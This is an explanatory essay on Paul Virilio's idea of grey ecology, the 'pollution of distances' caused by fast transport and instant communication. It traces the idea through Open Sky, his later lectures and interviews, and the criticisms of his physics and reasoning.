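# Paul Virilio's grey ecology and the pollution of distances

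## What is grey ecology, and which of Virilio's ideas does it rest on?

Grey ecology is a proposed branch of ecology that would study how fast transport and instant communication wear away the distances, delays and scale of the human world. The French urbanist and writer Paul Virilio (1932–2018) named it. Its subject would be what he called the pollution of distances, the loss people suffer when far places stop feeling far and waiting disappears. Ordinary environmentalism, or green ecology, deals instead with the pollution of substances (air, water, animals and plants). In *La Vitesse de libération* (1995), translated into English as *Open Sky* (1997), Virilio complained that ecologists talked constantly about substances and left distances out.

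If a new high-speed railway were built, a green ecologist would consider the fields lost under the track and the noise beside it. Virilio objected that environmental scientists consider only the damage that motorways, railway lines and airports do to the landscape. A grey ecologist would also ask what happens to two towns, and to the country between them, once a day's journey takes an hour. To call this "pollution" is to assume that the old distance was worth having. Many commuters would dispute that, so Virilio has to argue for it.

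The colour seems to come from the novelist Paul Morand, whom Virilio quotes just before he proposes the name. Morand wrote in 1937 that speed kills colour, and that a gyroscope turns grey when it spins fast. Virilio proposed "grey ecology" as a name for the study of the pollution of distances, but a New Left Review article on one of his later books uses it for the pollution itself, describing military commands as preparing a "grey ecology" of polluted distances.

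### Bunkers, buildings and the lived world

Virilio came to the subject through war and architecture. *Beyond Postmodernism?*, Armitage's overview of his thought, records that he left Paris for Nantes in 1939 as a child evacuee and saw the German invasion from there. The sea was an hour away, but the coast was a forbidden zone. In an interview with Armitage (1999), *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*, Virilio said that he rushed to the beach at the liberation, saw the sea for the first time, and found the beach littered with concrete bunkers. They belonged to the Atlantic Wall, a chain of some 15,000 that ran as far as Denmark. He spent years sketching and photographing them, and concluded that the builders had organised thousands of kilometres of coast so that soldiers could control it by sight. On this view, people arrange a territory through what they can see and how they can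 move.

Virilio had no formal training as an architect, according to the European Graduate School's profile *Paul Virilio*. He worked in stained glass, founded an architecture group with the architect Claude Parent in 1963, and began teaching at the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris after the student revolt of 1968, at the students' request. There, he told Armitage, he realised that an architect's raw material is space, not brick or concrete, because one has to construct a space before building anything in it. In the same answer, he concluded that people can damage this material too: "Not only matter is threatened, space too is being destroyed."

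The other source is phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as a person lives it, before measurement or theory. Virilio attended the lectures of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) made the body central to phenomenology. People perceive the world through bodies that can walk, reach and get tired. A walker, for example, can feel that a hill is steep without knowing its height in metres.

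Virilio's grey ecology depends on the philosophical view that distance as people experience it is part of the environment, and not only a private impression of it. It depends on this view more than on any fact about trains or telephones. Paris and Nantes are as many kilometres apart as they were in 1939. If distance means only the number of kilometres, it has not changed, and a grey ecologist has nothing to study.

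### Dromology, the study of speed

Virilio called his life's work dromology, the study of speed and its effects on society, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or running. He told Armitage that historians who follow wealth should also follow speed, since the people who move or send messages fastest tend to rule. He pictured a pyramid of speeds that matches the pyramid of wealth, with cavalry and sea power near the top in ancient societies and fast data near the top in modern ones.

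His best-known case is the walled town. In Armitage's summary of *Speed and Politics* (1977), the feudal fortress controlled movement by keeping attackers out and letting the authorities govern the flow of people inside. Once weapons became faster and easier to move, walls no longer protected anyone, a war of movement replaced the siege, and the fortified city disappeared. Virilio offered this as a rival to Karl Marx's economic account of how feudalism became capitalism. His account attributes a lot of history to one cause, but grey ecology does not depend on it. Dromology as political history is about which side is faster, whereas grey ecology is about what remains of the ground between them.

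Grey ecology draws on Virilio's maxim, written in 1995, that speed is not a phenomenon but the relation between phenomena. A ship's speed, for example, is a ratio of distance to time that holds between the ship and whatever it moves past. If that speed doubles, the port is half as many days away, people cross the ocean more often, and families on opposite shores may begin to think of each other as neighbours. So Virilio would treat a faster vehicle as a change in how everything along the route relates to everything else, not as one more object in an otherwise unchanged world.

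He then called speed "relativity itself", meaning Albert Einstein's theory. This claim is much weaker. Einstein's equations do change the time on a moving clock, but for a passenger who flies round the world the change is less than a millionth of a second, far too little to explain why the world feels small to air travellers. Virilio partly conceded the point to Armitage, saying that he meant "Not the physicists' relativity, but our relativity", the kind people experience through their telephones and timetables. The maxim requires only that speed is distance over time, not Einstein's theory. In a 2007 lecture, which Burk (2022) published in part in *An Eco-Phenomenological Heritage of Paul Virilio*, Virilio called dromology an approximation and doubted that he would read a professor's treatise on it.

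### Two revolutions in speed

Virilio divided modern acceleration into two revolutions. The first, in transport, began in the nineteenth century with the railway and continued with the car and the aircraft. Its speeds are relative, in that a train is faster than a horse and slower than a jet, and a driver can always accelerate or brake. Virilio collected advertising slogans about Concorde wiping out the Atlantic and the Airbus shrinking France to a square ninety minutes across. He thought passengers benefited from this revolution but were sometimes also its victims without knowing it.

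The transmission revolution came with radio, television and computer networks. These send signals at the speed of electromagnetic waves, about 300,000 kilometres per second in empty space. Virilio called this speed absolute because no technology can exceed it.

He explained the difference by dividing a journey into departure, travel and arrival. Trains and aircraft shortened the travel, but the traveller still had to leave home and spend some hours getting there. Instant transmission removes both the departure and the travel. Pictures, voices and data arrive without anyone having set out, a condition Virilio called "generalised arrival".

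Virilio's dates are rough. He told Armitage that messages had hardly got faster through the ages, giving pigeons as his example, and that they sped up only in the twentieth century. This overlooks the electric telegraph, which joined Europe and North America by a lasting cable in 1866. The oversight doesn't weaken the distinction, which depends on the kind of speed rather than the century.

Some arithmetic, not taken from Virilio, illustrates the gap. The Earth's circumference is about 40,000 kilometres.

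| What goes round the Earth | Speed | Time for one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A walker who never stops | 5 km/h | 333 days |
| An airliner | 900 km/h | 44 hours |
| A spacecraft | 28,000 km/h | 86 minutes |
| A signal at the speed of light | 300,000 km/s | 0.13 seconds |

Between the walker and the spacecraft, the time falls by a factor of 5,600. Between the spacecraft and the signal it falls by a further factor of nearly 39,000, and the signal carries nobody with it. (The 28,000 km/h is Virilio's figure. He called it escape velocity, the literal meaning of his French title, but it is roughly the speed of a low orbit. Leaving the Earth's gravity altogether takes about 40,000 km/h.)

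A delay of 0.13 seconds is almost too short to notice. Communication or action at a distance with no noticeable delay happens in real time, a term central to most of Virilio's later work. Engineers contrast real time with deferred time, as when a station records a programme and broadcasts it later. Virilio thought it should instead be contrasted with the *present*, the here and now of a person in a place. Someone who watches a live broadcast shares a moment with people thousands of kilometres away, so that moment is no longer tied to the room where the viewer sits. He also stressed that real time lets people act from afar as well as watch, for example by buying, selling, steering or switching things on, and he expected this remote action to matter more than television had.

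Real time depends on the Earth being small, which Virilio sometimes forgot. *La Vitesse de libération* describes a NASA project for a suit that would let its wearer operate a robot on Mars, and so be in two places at once, whatever the distance. But a radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars and as long again to return, so the operator would be steering by images at least three minutes old. Virilio was right in his interview with Armitage, where he said that the speed of light amounts to little across the cosmos but reduces the Earth to nothing.

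### The ship and the shipwreck

The second half of dromology concerns accidents. Virilio held that whoever invents a technology also invents its accident. The ship brought the shipwreck, the railway brought the derailment and the aeroplane brought the crash. He thought that people admire the vehicle but treat the wreck as bad luck, when both come from the same invention.

An integral accident, which *Open Sky* calls a general accident, happens everywhere at once, whereas a shipwreck like that of the *Titanic* happens in one place. Virilio traced it to the speed of transmission. When instant signals connect every point, a failure at one point can reach all the others before anybody can respond. His favourite case was the stock market crash of October 1987, which he blamed on automatic trading programs that spread each fall in prices as fast as the exchanges could quote it. He described the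 Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s as an integral accident, then corrected himself to "almost".

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl, another of his examples, fits the term poorly, because its fallout drifted on the wind for days and lay thickest near the plant. He seems to use the term there to mean little more than a very large disaster, so a reader has to check whether he means that or an accident that happens instantly and everywhere.

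The missing location matters most for grey ecology, because the world did not shrink at any one site that people could visit. A ship sinks when something goes wrong, but distances shrink when aircraft land on time and the network works as its builders intended, a difference that the comparison with a shipwreck tends to hide. Virilio accepted the consequence, and in the 2007 lecture he called the replacement of the world's expanse by speed an integral accident in its own right. This stretches the word "accident" a long way, but it explains why he wanted an ecology for the problem rather than a safety inspectorate, since inspectors look for faults and there may be none here.

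### The books before *Open Sky*

In that lecture, Virilio named three of his earlier books as steps towards the idea. *L'insécurité du territoire* ("The Insecurity of Territory", 1976) dealt with military deterrence and European politics and, by his own account, already introduced the "twilight of place". *L'espace critique* (1984, translated as *The Lost Dimension*) described a space in critical condition, about to become virtual, and a city whose inhabitants no longer meet its limits at a wall or a gate. *L'inertie polaire* (1990, translated as *Polar Inertia*) described the end point of real time as a person who has no reason to leave the room because everything arrives there. Virilio's model for this person was the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes.

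Virilio used the title "Gray Ecology" three years before "L'écologie grise" appeared as a chapter of *La Vitesse de libération* in 1995. The contents list of Anyone Corporation's *Anywhere*, a volume from an architecture conference at Yufuin, Japan, in June 1992, includes a text by him with that title, alongside pieces by the philosopher Jacques Derrida and the architects Rem Koolhaas and Frank Gehry. Davidson edited the volume, and Rizzoli published it in New York the same year. Virilio therefore first presented the name to architects.

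## How does Open Sky argue that distance can be polluted?

Virilio presents his argument in *Open Sky* out of order. Most of it is in two chapters, "La perspective du temps réel" ("The Perspective of Real Time") and "L'écologie grise" ("Grey Ecology"), and its best example is in a third. In *Science Friction*, a friendly 1997 review of the translation, Johnson described the book's nine chapters as ones "that say the same thing nine different ways". The argument begins with what ecologists measure and ends with people who feel confined on their own planet.

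In Virilio's account, ecologists track substances. He wrote that unless they also studied time, ecology would be no more than a public administration of stocks, with their profits and losses. Transport planners do measure travel time, but as something to reduce, so they always count a shorter journey as a gain. Virilio wanted to count the harm as well. He called it dromospheric pollution, from the same Greek word as dromology, and said that it was reducing the planet's expanse to almost nothing.

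### The life-size world

This pollution affects what Virilio called *grandeur-nature*, an ordinary French phrase used to describe a full-size statue or model. He played on the word "nature" in the phrase, saying that grey ecologists would protect *grandeur-nature* as green ecologists protect nature. The English translation uses "life-size", and in the passage Johnson quoted, the pollution of the life-size "reduces to nothing earth's scale and size".

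"Life-size" means the scale of the world as a moving body experiences it. Virilio held that people inhabit this scale, with its lengths of space and time, as much as they inhabit air and soil. Suppose a village is three hours' walk from its market. The length of the walk determines when the villagers get up, how much they carry and whether they stay the night. If a bus cuts the journey to fifteen minutes, the air and soil may be much the same, but the scale of the villagers' environment has changed.

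Virilio then conceded that the Earth is 40,000 kilometres round and "that is nothing", and that only geographers and mapmakers care about the measured gap between two points. A man, a gull or a spider carries the extent of its surroundings with it as it moves, and for people distance consists of knowledge, memory and comparison. So if fast transport damages anything, it damages a relation between people and places rather than the kilometres themselves. That relation includes how much of a day a journey takes and what the traveller learns on the way.

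Virilio thought philosophers had no word for this relation. They had "objective" for things and "subjective" for minds, so he coined "trajective" for the movement from here to there. He thought the same oversight explained why nobody seems to resent dromospheric pollution. That explanation is a little too convenient, since the reason may be that people like shorter journeys.

### From the next street to the screen

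Virilio divided nearness into three kinds, which appeared one after another. Bodily nearness, which he called "metabolic", exists between people who can reach each other under their own power or an animal's. Mechanical nearness came with the train, the car and the lift. Electromagnetic nearness comes from instant signals, as when someone in Paris and someone in Tokyo meet by video. He expected it to extend to touch, through gloves that would pass on pressure from a distant object.

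Virilio noticed that many passengers on high-speed trains doze and that airlines show films on long flights. These passengers still cross the distance, whereas people on a video call stay where they are. To illustrate this contrast, he quoted a letter that Franz Kafka wrote to Milena Jesenská in 1922. Kafka said that humanity had invented the railway, the car and the aeroplane to restore natural relations between people, but that the other side had answered with the telegraph, the telephone and the wireless, on which ghosts would feed.

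Kafka's letter supports the distinction between transport and transmission, but it also counts against part of the argument. Kafka saw the train as a remedy because it brought people together in person, whereas Virilio counted it as a polluter, though a lesser one. Someone who takes the train to see a friend has shortened the distance, but has also made a visit that distance used to prevent. Virilio feared that people would grow close to those far away and become strangers to their neighbours, but his argument about distance doesn't depend on that fear.

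### The lift beside the stairs

Virilio connected these kinds of nearness to the size of the world through effort. An expanse exists, he wrote, only through movement that takes some time and tires the person moving. He linked this to a law of least effort, which he thought had always driven technology. People take a lift rather than the stairs beside it, and ride a moving walkway rather than walk down a long metro corridor. Posting a letter is easier than sending a messenger, and sending an electrical pulse is easier still.

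Open Sky's core argument is that effort gives distance its size, so technology shrinks distance as it removes effort. Instant action is the last step, because it lets a person see, hear and switch things on at the far side of the world with no more effort than across the room.

The law is too strong as Virilio stated it, because some people do take the stairs. One exception is his own example, Gérard d'Aboville, who rowed alone across the Pacific in 1991 when he could have flown. D'Aboville wrote in his journal that he had had to build a mental universe in which the distance covered was master, and that he was tempted to give up once he stopped making progress. Virilio read this as a parable about what happens to people when distance no longer counts. The example is good evidence that effort can make distance matter, but it does little to show that distance has gone, since the Pacific was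 as wide for d'Aboville as for any sailor before the airliner.

Virilio's remarks on sport contain the beginnings of a reply. He observed that athletes and racing drivers need a stadium or a track, a closed loop that exists only for their performance. D'Aboville's ocean had become something like that, a place for an effort that no one else needs to make. A few people rowed across it for the challenge, but it was no longer an ocean that every emigrant had to reckon with.

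Virilio gave a better version of the lift example when he told Armitage that "the moment we acquired the mechanical lift, we lost the staircase". He meant that the grand staircase had shrunk to a service or emergency stair. This version does not depend on anyone's laziness, because once every building has a lift, architects stop designing stairs that people would enjoy climbing, and even those who would rather walk lose them.

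Psychologists have tested a small part of the other claim, that effort gives distance its size. The 2022 meta-analysis *Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see* pooled experiments in which people judged distances while carrying a load, most often a backpack of about a fifth of their body weight. People with a load gave longer estimates than people without one when they answered in words or matched the distance by walking in virtual reality. The difference disappeared in blind walking, in which participants look at a target and then walk to it without seeing. The load may therefore have affected people's reports more than their perception of distance.

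Single experiments are no more decisive. In *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (2021), participants found a full backpack heavy and walked more slowly with it, but their estimates stayed the same. In *The Action Constraints of an Object Increase Distance Estimation in Extrapersonal Space* (2019), people judged the distance they would push a trolley to be longer when the trolley was heavy. But the effect was significant only when the trolley stood near them, and the books that made it heavy also hid more of the floor.

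Results like these can't support the claim that without fatigue there is no expanse. They also concern distances that participants can see, whereas Virilio was writing about countries and oceans. But he needs only the weaker claim that time and effort are among the main ways people learn how far away a place is. For example, someone who has walked from Paris to Nantes knows something about the country between them that a passenger who slept through the journey does not.

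### Feeling shut in

Virilio concluded that people would come to feel imprisoned. Each generation used to leave its familiar neighbourhood to find out how deep the world was. He predicted that future generations would learn almost from birth that everything was within reach and that their habitat was narrow. He compared them to a man who hears that it will rain tomorrow and finds that today is already spoiled. He wrote that claustrophobia had become a major risk for humanity.

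Virilio asked whether Mother Earth had become humanity's phantom limb. An amputee may still feel a missing arm, and an artificial arm can make the feeling stronger. He suggested that telecommunications might similarly heighten the ghostly presence of a world that people had stopped moving through. The comparison is memorable, but the people he worried about fail to feel a distance that still exists, which is the reverse of feeling a missing arm.

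His evidence for this step is thin, consisting mostly of remarks by travellers. The solo sailor Jacques-Yves Le Toumelin, for example, said that the world had shrunk terribly and that people no longer travelled but only moved about. Some of the remarks don't quite fit his argument. Théodore Monod, a naturalist who explored the Sahara, found nothing so crushing as seeing, as he set out, the place he would reach that evening or the next day. He was complaining about an open view and a slow journey, neither of which depends on machines. Virilio also quoted Zhao Fusan, who said that modern travellers find the world less exotic but would be wrong to think it was becoming uniform.

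In his interview with Armitage, Virilio called the coming inertia "a possibility, a potentiality", but then added that people who could be inert "are already inert". That does not follow, because a person with a fast connection, unlike a prisoner, can leave the house and often does. If such a person still feels shut in, the complaint must be that no place outside feels like somewhere else any more. Some people may well feel that, but *Open Sky* does not show how many.

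### Why the ecology is grey

Morand's line about the gyroscope fits the argument closely. He wrote it when, as Virilio noted, French workers were enjoying their new paid holidays. A painted gyroscope keeps its colours while it spins, but an onlooker sees grey because they pass too fast for the eye to separate. The colours reappear when it stops. Similarly, a fast train doesn't change the distance between two towns, and anyone who gets off and walks will still experience it. The image is consistent with what Virilio said about geographers. It also suggests that the damage is reversible, which is more hopeful than anything else in the chapter.

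Grey also suits an ecology of cities. Virilio assigned the new discipline to the "archipelagos of cities", linked by telecommunications, that he expected to reorganise Europe and the world. He thought they would merge into one world-city and leave the countryside idle. As a precedent he cited the poet Namatianus, who, he said, had reproached Caesar for turning a world into a city. (Namatianus actually addressed the line to Rome, and meant it as praise.)

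At the end of the chapter, Virilio compared grey ecology with an equally grey, or colourless, ontology. Ontology is the philosophical study of what it is to exist, and his answer was that to exist is to be in a particular place, here and now, in a world with weight and extent. On this view, a loss of distance would harm existence itself as well as the pleasure of travel. But the harm also becomes harder to explain, because if every living thing is always somewhere, a telephone can't change that. A woman in Nantes who is talking to Tokyo is still in Nantes. The call may take her attention away from the room, but that is a smaller, psychological loss.

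### What the physics adds

Virilio presented much of this in the vocabulary of relativity, and the physicists Sokal and Bricmont objected in *Fashionable Nonsense*, a book about the misuse of science by French theorists. They gave him a chapter and took several of their examples from *La Vitesse de libération*. They found it "a bit surprising" that a specialist on speed had mistakenly described acceleration and deceleration as positive and negative velocities. A car that holds a steady 130 km/h on a straight road has a high velocity but no acceleration.

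Their more serious target was his "third interval". Virilio wrote that intervals of time and of space had organised human history, and that a third kind, the interval of light, had only recently emerged. Physicists do use intervals of three kinds. Take two events a time *t* and a distance *d* apart, write *c* for the speed of light, and work out

(*ct*)² − *d*²

The interval is time-like if the result is positive, space-like if it is negative and light-like if it is zero. (Some physicists reverse the signs.) A radio signal from Paris to Tokyo covers roughly 10,000 kilometres in a thirtieth of a second, so the two terms cancel and the result is zero, even though neither the distance nor the delay is zero. The result is also zero for candlelight crossing a room, so light-like intervals have existed for as long as light has. Sokal and Bricmont concluded that the phrase was a pedantic way of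 alluding to modern telecommunications.

Sokal and Bricmont also criticized the word "dromospheric". In *The Lost Dimension*, Virilio had said that a "logistic equation", mass multiplied by speed, described "dromospheric space". But the logistic equation describes population growth, among other things, and mass times velocity is momentum. Sokal and Bricmont called dromospheric space Virilio's own invention. His argument for dromospheric pollution shares the term but doesn't use the equation.

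Virilio also confused the "escape velocity" of the French title with the speed of a low orbit. Elsewhere in the book he gave about 11.2 kilometres per second, the correct figure according to the European Space Agency's explainer *Space velocity*, but he called it an acceleration. The confusion hardly weakens his argument. In *When Eyesight is Fully Industrialised*, a 1997 review of the translation, Kerrigan took the title as sardonic, since the astronauts' liberation is an illusion. An astronaut in low orbit suits that reading well, because he circles the Earth without getting away from it.

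Most of the argument, including the complaint about ecologists, the idea of the life-size and the link between effort and distance, does not depend on relativity. Electromagnetic proximity requires only a delay too short to notice, so signals need not travel at the full speed of light. In glass fibre they travel at about two-thirds of that speed and take a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth instead of seven hundredths, but callers hardly notice. Virilio's claim that acceleration had reached a final wall does depend on physics, but it needs only the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Engineers therefore have just hundredths of a second left to save.

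The law of least effort is less well supported. Virilio said that it rested on gravity, like the motion of the planets, and he used "least effort" and "least action" as if they meant the same thing. In physics, the principle of least action is a mathematical rule for working out the path of a ball or a planet, and it doesn't describe saving effort. Without support from physics, least effort is a rule of thumb about people. It has exceptions, so people can resist the tendency towards a motionless humanity.

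Sokal and Bricmont said they sympathised with many of Virilio's political and social views, and regretted that the "pseudo-physics" did not help the cause. Judging by *Open Sky*, they were right that the physics is unsound and that it does not help him.

### Is it really pollution?

A harder objection is that Virilio may just be using "pollution" as a name for a change he disliked. Mercury in a river is there whether or not anyone minds, and a chemist can measure it. Virilio admitted that speed doesn't change the number of kilometres between places, and that true distance is in the soul.

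The best defence of the idea that distance can be polluted is a comparison with noise. Virilio mentioned the noise of big cities as a familiar pollution, though he did not develop the parallel. Noise does not change the air chemically, and it bothers only creatures that can hear. Light pollution is a closer parallel, because it hides the stars from people on the ground without affecting them. Governments regulate both, so pollution can consist of damage to a relation between people and their surroundings.

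Like noise, the loss of distance can also affect people who did not cause it. Suppose a fast train brings a town within an hour of Paris. Parisians buy weekend houses, prices rise, and a resident who never boards the train now lives in a suburb. She has lost a distance she did not choose to give up, much as the walker in a modern building has lost the grand staircase. "Pollution" describes her loss almost literally, but it is a metaphor when applied to a passenger who buys a ticket to arrive sooner.

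The comparison with noise is weakest on measurement. Noise is measured in decibels, and doctors can say roughly how much of it harms sleep. Travel time could serve as a unit for distance, but no one has shown how short it must be to cause harm. Virilio ran into this problem when he asked how long it would be before the law imposed a speed limit to protect distances. Unlike ordinary limits, which exist to prevent crashes, this one would prevent the exhaustion of "time-distances" and the inertia that he thought would follow, which he punningly called parking accidents.

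Virilio raises the speed limit only as a question and proposes no figure and no authority to enforce it. The idea at least makes sense on a road. A town 400 kilometres away is about three hours off at 130 km/h and five hours off at 80, so a lower limit would make the country larger for drivers. For signals, a legislator would have to order a delay, for instance by holding every message for an hour. Either rule would restore distance for everyone, including people who urgently need to cross it, such as a daughter whose father has just gone into a distant hospital.

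## What did Virilio add in his later lectures, interviews and books?

In May 1996, a year after *Open Sky* appeared in French, *Wired* printed an interview with Virilio by the political scientist James Der Derian. In the longer version, published in the online journal *SPEED*, Virilio more bluntly called the problem "speed pollution". He repeated that future generations would feel shut in, but he now blamed only the speed of information, whereas *Open Sky* had also blamed trains and aircraft.

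He ended by saying that "interactivity is to real space what radioactivity is to the atmosphere." By interactivity he meant people acting on one another from afar in real time. The comparison might explain why people living with speed pollution don't complain, since it may be as hard to notice as radioactivity, which nobody can see or smell. But a Geiger counter detects radiation, and doctors know roughly what dose makes people ill. Virilio had no instrument for detecting speed pollution and no estimate of a harmful dose, the same problem he had with noise.

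### The lectures at La Rochelle

Virilio returned to the subject at length in the spring of 2007, when he lectured for two days at the University of La Rochelle to about fifty students and alumni of the European Graduate School. The lectures became the book *Grey Ecology* (2010), translated by Drew Burk.

*Open Sky* had put grey ecology beside green ecology, but in the part of the La Rochelle lectures that Burk published, Virilio called the pollution of time and distance "much more severe" than the pollution of material substances. A little later he said that real time does not do damage the way global warming and water shortages do, and that its gravity is of a different kind. The second remark undermines the first, because harms of different kinds are hard to rank. People who are short of water would probably reverse his ranking.

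Virilio justified the ranking with an idea from architecture. He thought size comes first in everything, as it does in a building. A man measures between one and two metres, he said, and anything 20 metres tall is not a man. He could have added that a person ten times as tall would weigh about a thousand times as much, on leg bones with only a hundred times the cross-section, and could not stand up. So size helps make some things what they are. But the Earth only feels smaller, and Virilio still had to show that this is as serious as if it had actually shrunk.

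### Finitude, Venice and claustrophobia

Virilio complained that readers took his work for an apocalyptic prophecy. He called the end of the world "a concept without a future". He was interested in the world's finitude, the fact that "a world is only a world", just as an apple is only an apple.

In *Open Sky*, speed makes the world small, but in the later lectures it often seems to show people how small the world has always been. It is hard to see why learning this would count as pollution. Virilio's position makes more sense if he meant that the Earth used to be inexhaustible in practice, because few people who walked or sailed ever came near its limits.

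His story about Venice fits that reading. A friend showing him round proposed several more places, after which he would have seen everything. Virilio refused, because he wanted to keep part of the city unknown and be able to come back. It is a rare case in his work of someone protecting a distance, and it required no law. But he nearly saw the whole city because his guide was attentive. Speed had little to do with it, since Venice has no cars and the two men were presumably on foot or in a boat.

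Virilio told his audience that he was claustrophobic. He said that some claustrophobic and asthmatic people already feared exhausting the world's variety, and that the fear would soon spread to the masses. He asked his listeners to imagine that in one or two generations people might spend a weekend at the circus in Tokyo, have drinks in New York and be back at work the next day, all for a dollar or two. Two generations have not yet passed, so it is too early to judge his prediction. Asthmatics do react to dirty air before other people, so he may have been giving an early warning, or he may have been generalizing from his own claustrophobia.

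He called the collective form of this fear siege fever. (The English text has "obsidian fever", but the French *fièvre obsidionale* comes from the Latin word for a siege.) He illustrated it with a journalist's story from the Warsaw Ghetto, where people left their windows open in midwinter because they were already under siege and did not want to shut themselves in further. The story is a strong example of confinement, but walls and armed guards confined those people, not speed. Burk, introducing the lectures in 2022, thought of the Covid pandemic. The pandemic is a closer match to Virilio's idea, since many people in lockdown had fast connections and still felt shut in, which suggests that a screen is a poor substitute for going out. But a virus and the law, rather than speed, kept them at home.

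Virilio saw the same fear in the search for planets around other stars. He quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that humanity's future would be secure once it set its sights on other planets. Virilio called this a "delirium" because it made the future depend on places without air or water. Hawking usually argued that people should settle space because a nuclear war or an engineered virus could kill everyone on a single planet. Virilio attributed anxiety to Hawking but did not respond to that argument.

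His claims about the journey were better founded. He said it would take 50,000 years with present technology, or perhaps six with something new. Light from the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, so a six-year trip would mean travelling at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. Virilio could have made more of the fact that speed has barely reduced the space between the stars, though nobody can live there.

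### A success that fails

Virilio described the integral accident in which speed replaces the world's expanse, although nothing breaks down, as the failure of a success. He insisted that he was not against progress, which he found "wonderfully catastrophic". He also said that the harm leaves no trace, because people always see faster transport and communication as progress. This claim was risky because if nothing could count as a trace, nobody could tell a world with the harm from one without it.

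One of his examples does have an observable effect. He hated appearing on television, where a guest has five seconds to reply, and he compared such debates to ping-pong. He said that people argue differently in a lifeboat than in a classroom, and that the time available affects what they say. Anyone can check this by comparing a hurried answer with a considered one. But the example concerns lost time rather than lost distance, since the host and guest may be sitting at the same table.

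Later in 2007 Virilio published *L'Université du désastre*, translated as *The University of Disaster*. Burk counts only two uses of "grey ecology" in it, both referring to an ecology of distances. Virilio continued to bring up the imaginary university of the title when interviewers asked him for a remedy.

### The 2009 interview and its critic

Antoine Mercier of the radio station France Culture interviewed Virilio on 9 January 2009, during the financial crisis. In the transcript, published in 2010 as *Il faudra demain une politique rythmologique* ("Tomorrow We Will Need a Politics of Rhythm"), Virilio described the crash as an integral accident and blamed the instant connections between banks. He said that farm cooperatives used to see the price of wheat change ten or fifteen times a year, and now saw that many changes every two or three days. He concluded that the Earth was too small for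 short-term profit, as it already was for progress.

"Too small" has two meanings here. Virilio reminded Mercier that humanity would need two or three Earths to go on developing as the West has done. That is a shortage of land, water and fuel, and the same consumption would cause it even if every journey took a month. Grey ecology concerns a planet that feels small because people can reach all of it at once. Virilio treated the shortage as if it were evidence for this feeling of smallness.

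Rhuthmos, the website that published the transcript, also published a hostile reply, *Réflexions sur une rythmique de l'apocalypse* (2010), written as a letter to a friend. The reply argues that Virilio uses metaphors in place of logical links, and its first example is his statement that people have polluted distances as well as substances. It adds that he never explains why faster interaction would be harmful in itself. It also objects on factual grounds that, two years into the crisis, the final crash had not come, literacy was still rising, and famines no longer reduced populations as they had a century earlier. Research on social time had also found that different groups live at different tempos and do not all share a single acceleration.

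The complaint about metaphor is fair to the interview, where Virilio moves from the pollution of substances to the pollution of distances in one sentence. It is less fair to *Open Sky*, where he at least argued that effort gives distance its size and that machines remove the effort. The complaint about harm is more damaging. Virilio partly answered it when he told Mercier that people who get ninety seconds to explain twenty years of writing rely on reflex instead of reflection. But this shows only that some tasks need time, and carrying a patient to hospital isn't one of those tasks.

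Virilio had already offered a defence of sorts at La Rochelle, when he said that dromology could only be approximate and was open to other interpretations. He gave a poor reason, "There is no precision when it comes to speed," since speed can be measured precisely. He would have done better to say that nobody has a scale for how far away a place feels. Either reason would excuse a rough estimate, but not the missing step in the argument that Rhuthmos had pointed to, because an approximate theory can still explain why its conclusions follow.

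### A third pollution

The phrase *écologie grise* occurs three times in Virilio's *L'administration de la peur* (2010; *The Administration of Fear*), a book-length interview with Bertrand Richard. Virilio recalled raising the idea in 1992, at the time of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which fits the date of his conference text in Japan. He now traced the colour to Hegel's "grey ontology" and did not mention Morand's gyroscope. He may have misremembered, because "grey ontology" is better known from the title of a 1975 book on Descartes by the philosopher Jean-Luc Marion. Nearly twenty years after the summit, he feared that people had made little progress in understanding the pollution of distances or finding ways to reduce it.

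Virilio later added a third pollution, of knowledge, to those of substances and distances. It arises when events move too fast for a human brain to follow, and he thought it had brought science to the edge of a crash. Some critics call Virilio a technological determinist, but Cubitt (2020), in *Virilio and Total Thought*, suggests that he might be better understood as an epistemological one, who gives ways of knowing the decisive role. Cubitt finds this tendency throughout Virilio's work, more clearly in the later writings, and the third pollution is consistent with that reading.

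Virilio's examples of events moving too fast for people included nuclear missiles and high-speed share trading. The missiles are the better example. In Cold War Europe, he said, they stood so close together that only computers could have reacted to an attack in time. He praised George Bush senior and Mikhail Gorbachev for procedures that kept the decision in human hands, and few people would deny that a delay is worth protecting there. In share trading, computers quote prices so quickly that traders with slower machines are no longer in the same market as the others, but that is a problem of some people being faster than their rivals, which dromology already covered.

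He was less convincing about office life. He wrote of a "dromospheric pressure" of speed on daily life and work, and saw its effects in a wave of suicides at the telephone company France Télécom, where a programme called "Time to move" kept managers changing posts. In 2019 a Paris court convicted former executives of harassment over how they had driven staff out, so the cause looks more like company policy than fast communication. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019), in *Virilio's Parting Song*, a scholarly summary of the book, write that the too-small Earth has "some relationship" to the ecological crisis and to this kind of stress, and Virilio himself was not much more exact.

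Richard also raised the possibility that, if the Earth is too small, people could meet through screens and avoid the ecological damage of travelling. Virilio replied that this was a sham and that such a life would be unliveable, because people have bodies and live in places. He did not discuss the fuel they would save. Green and grey ecology conflict here, because a video call that replaces a flight keeps the air cleaner but, by Virilio's account, pollutes distance more.

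### A university and a politics of rhythm

Virilio later proposed a "university of disaster", open to every discipline, to study the damage that progress does. He told Mercier that carmakers crash cars on purpose to make them safer, and that the university would do the same for progress. Mercier objected that in this crash there were real people in the car. Virilio agreed, but did not say how anyone could run the test safely. His later remedies did not include the speed limit he had wondered about in 1995, and he told Richard that his thinking had nothing to do with whether to slow down high-speed trains.

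He also said he would not be the one to create the university, and Burk reports that he thought of the book as "a message in a bottle". Rouselle (2012), in *Postmodern Pollution*, a review of *Grey Ecology*, lists that book as part of a University of Disaster series. Virilio saw promise in a "university of the singularity" that researchers had been planning at NASA, because he believed it would teach the limits of technology. He seems to have meant Singularity University, but its founders wanted to spread enthusiasm for fast-growing technologies.

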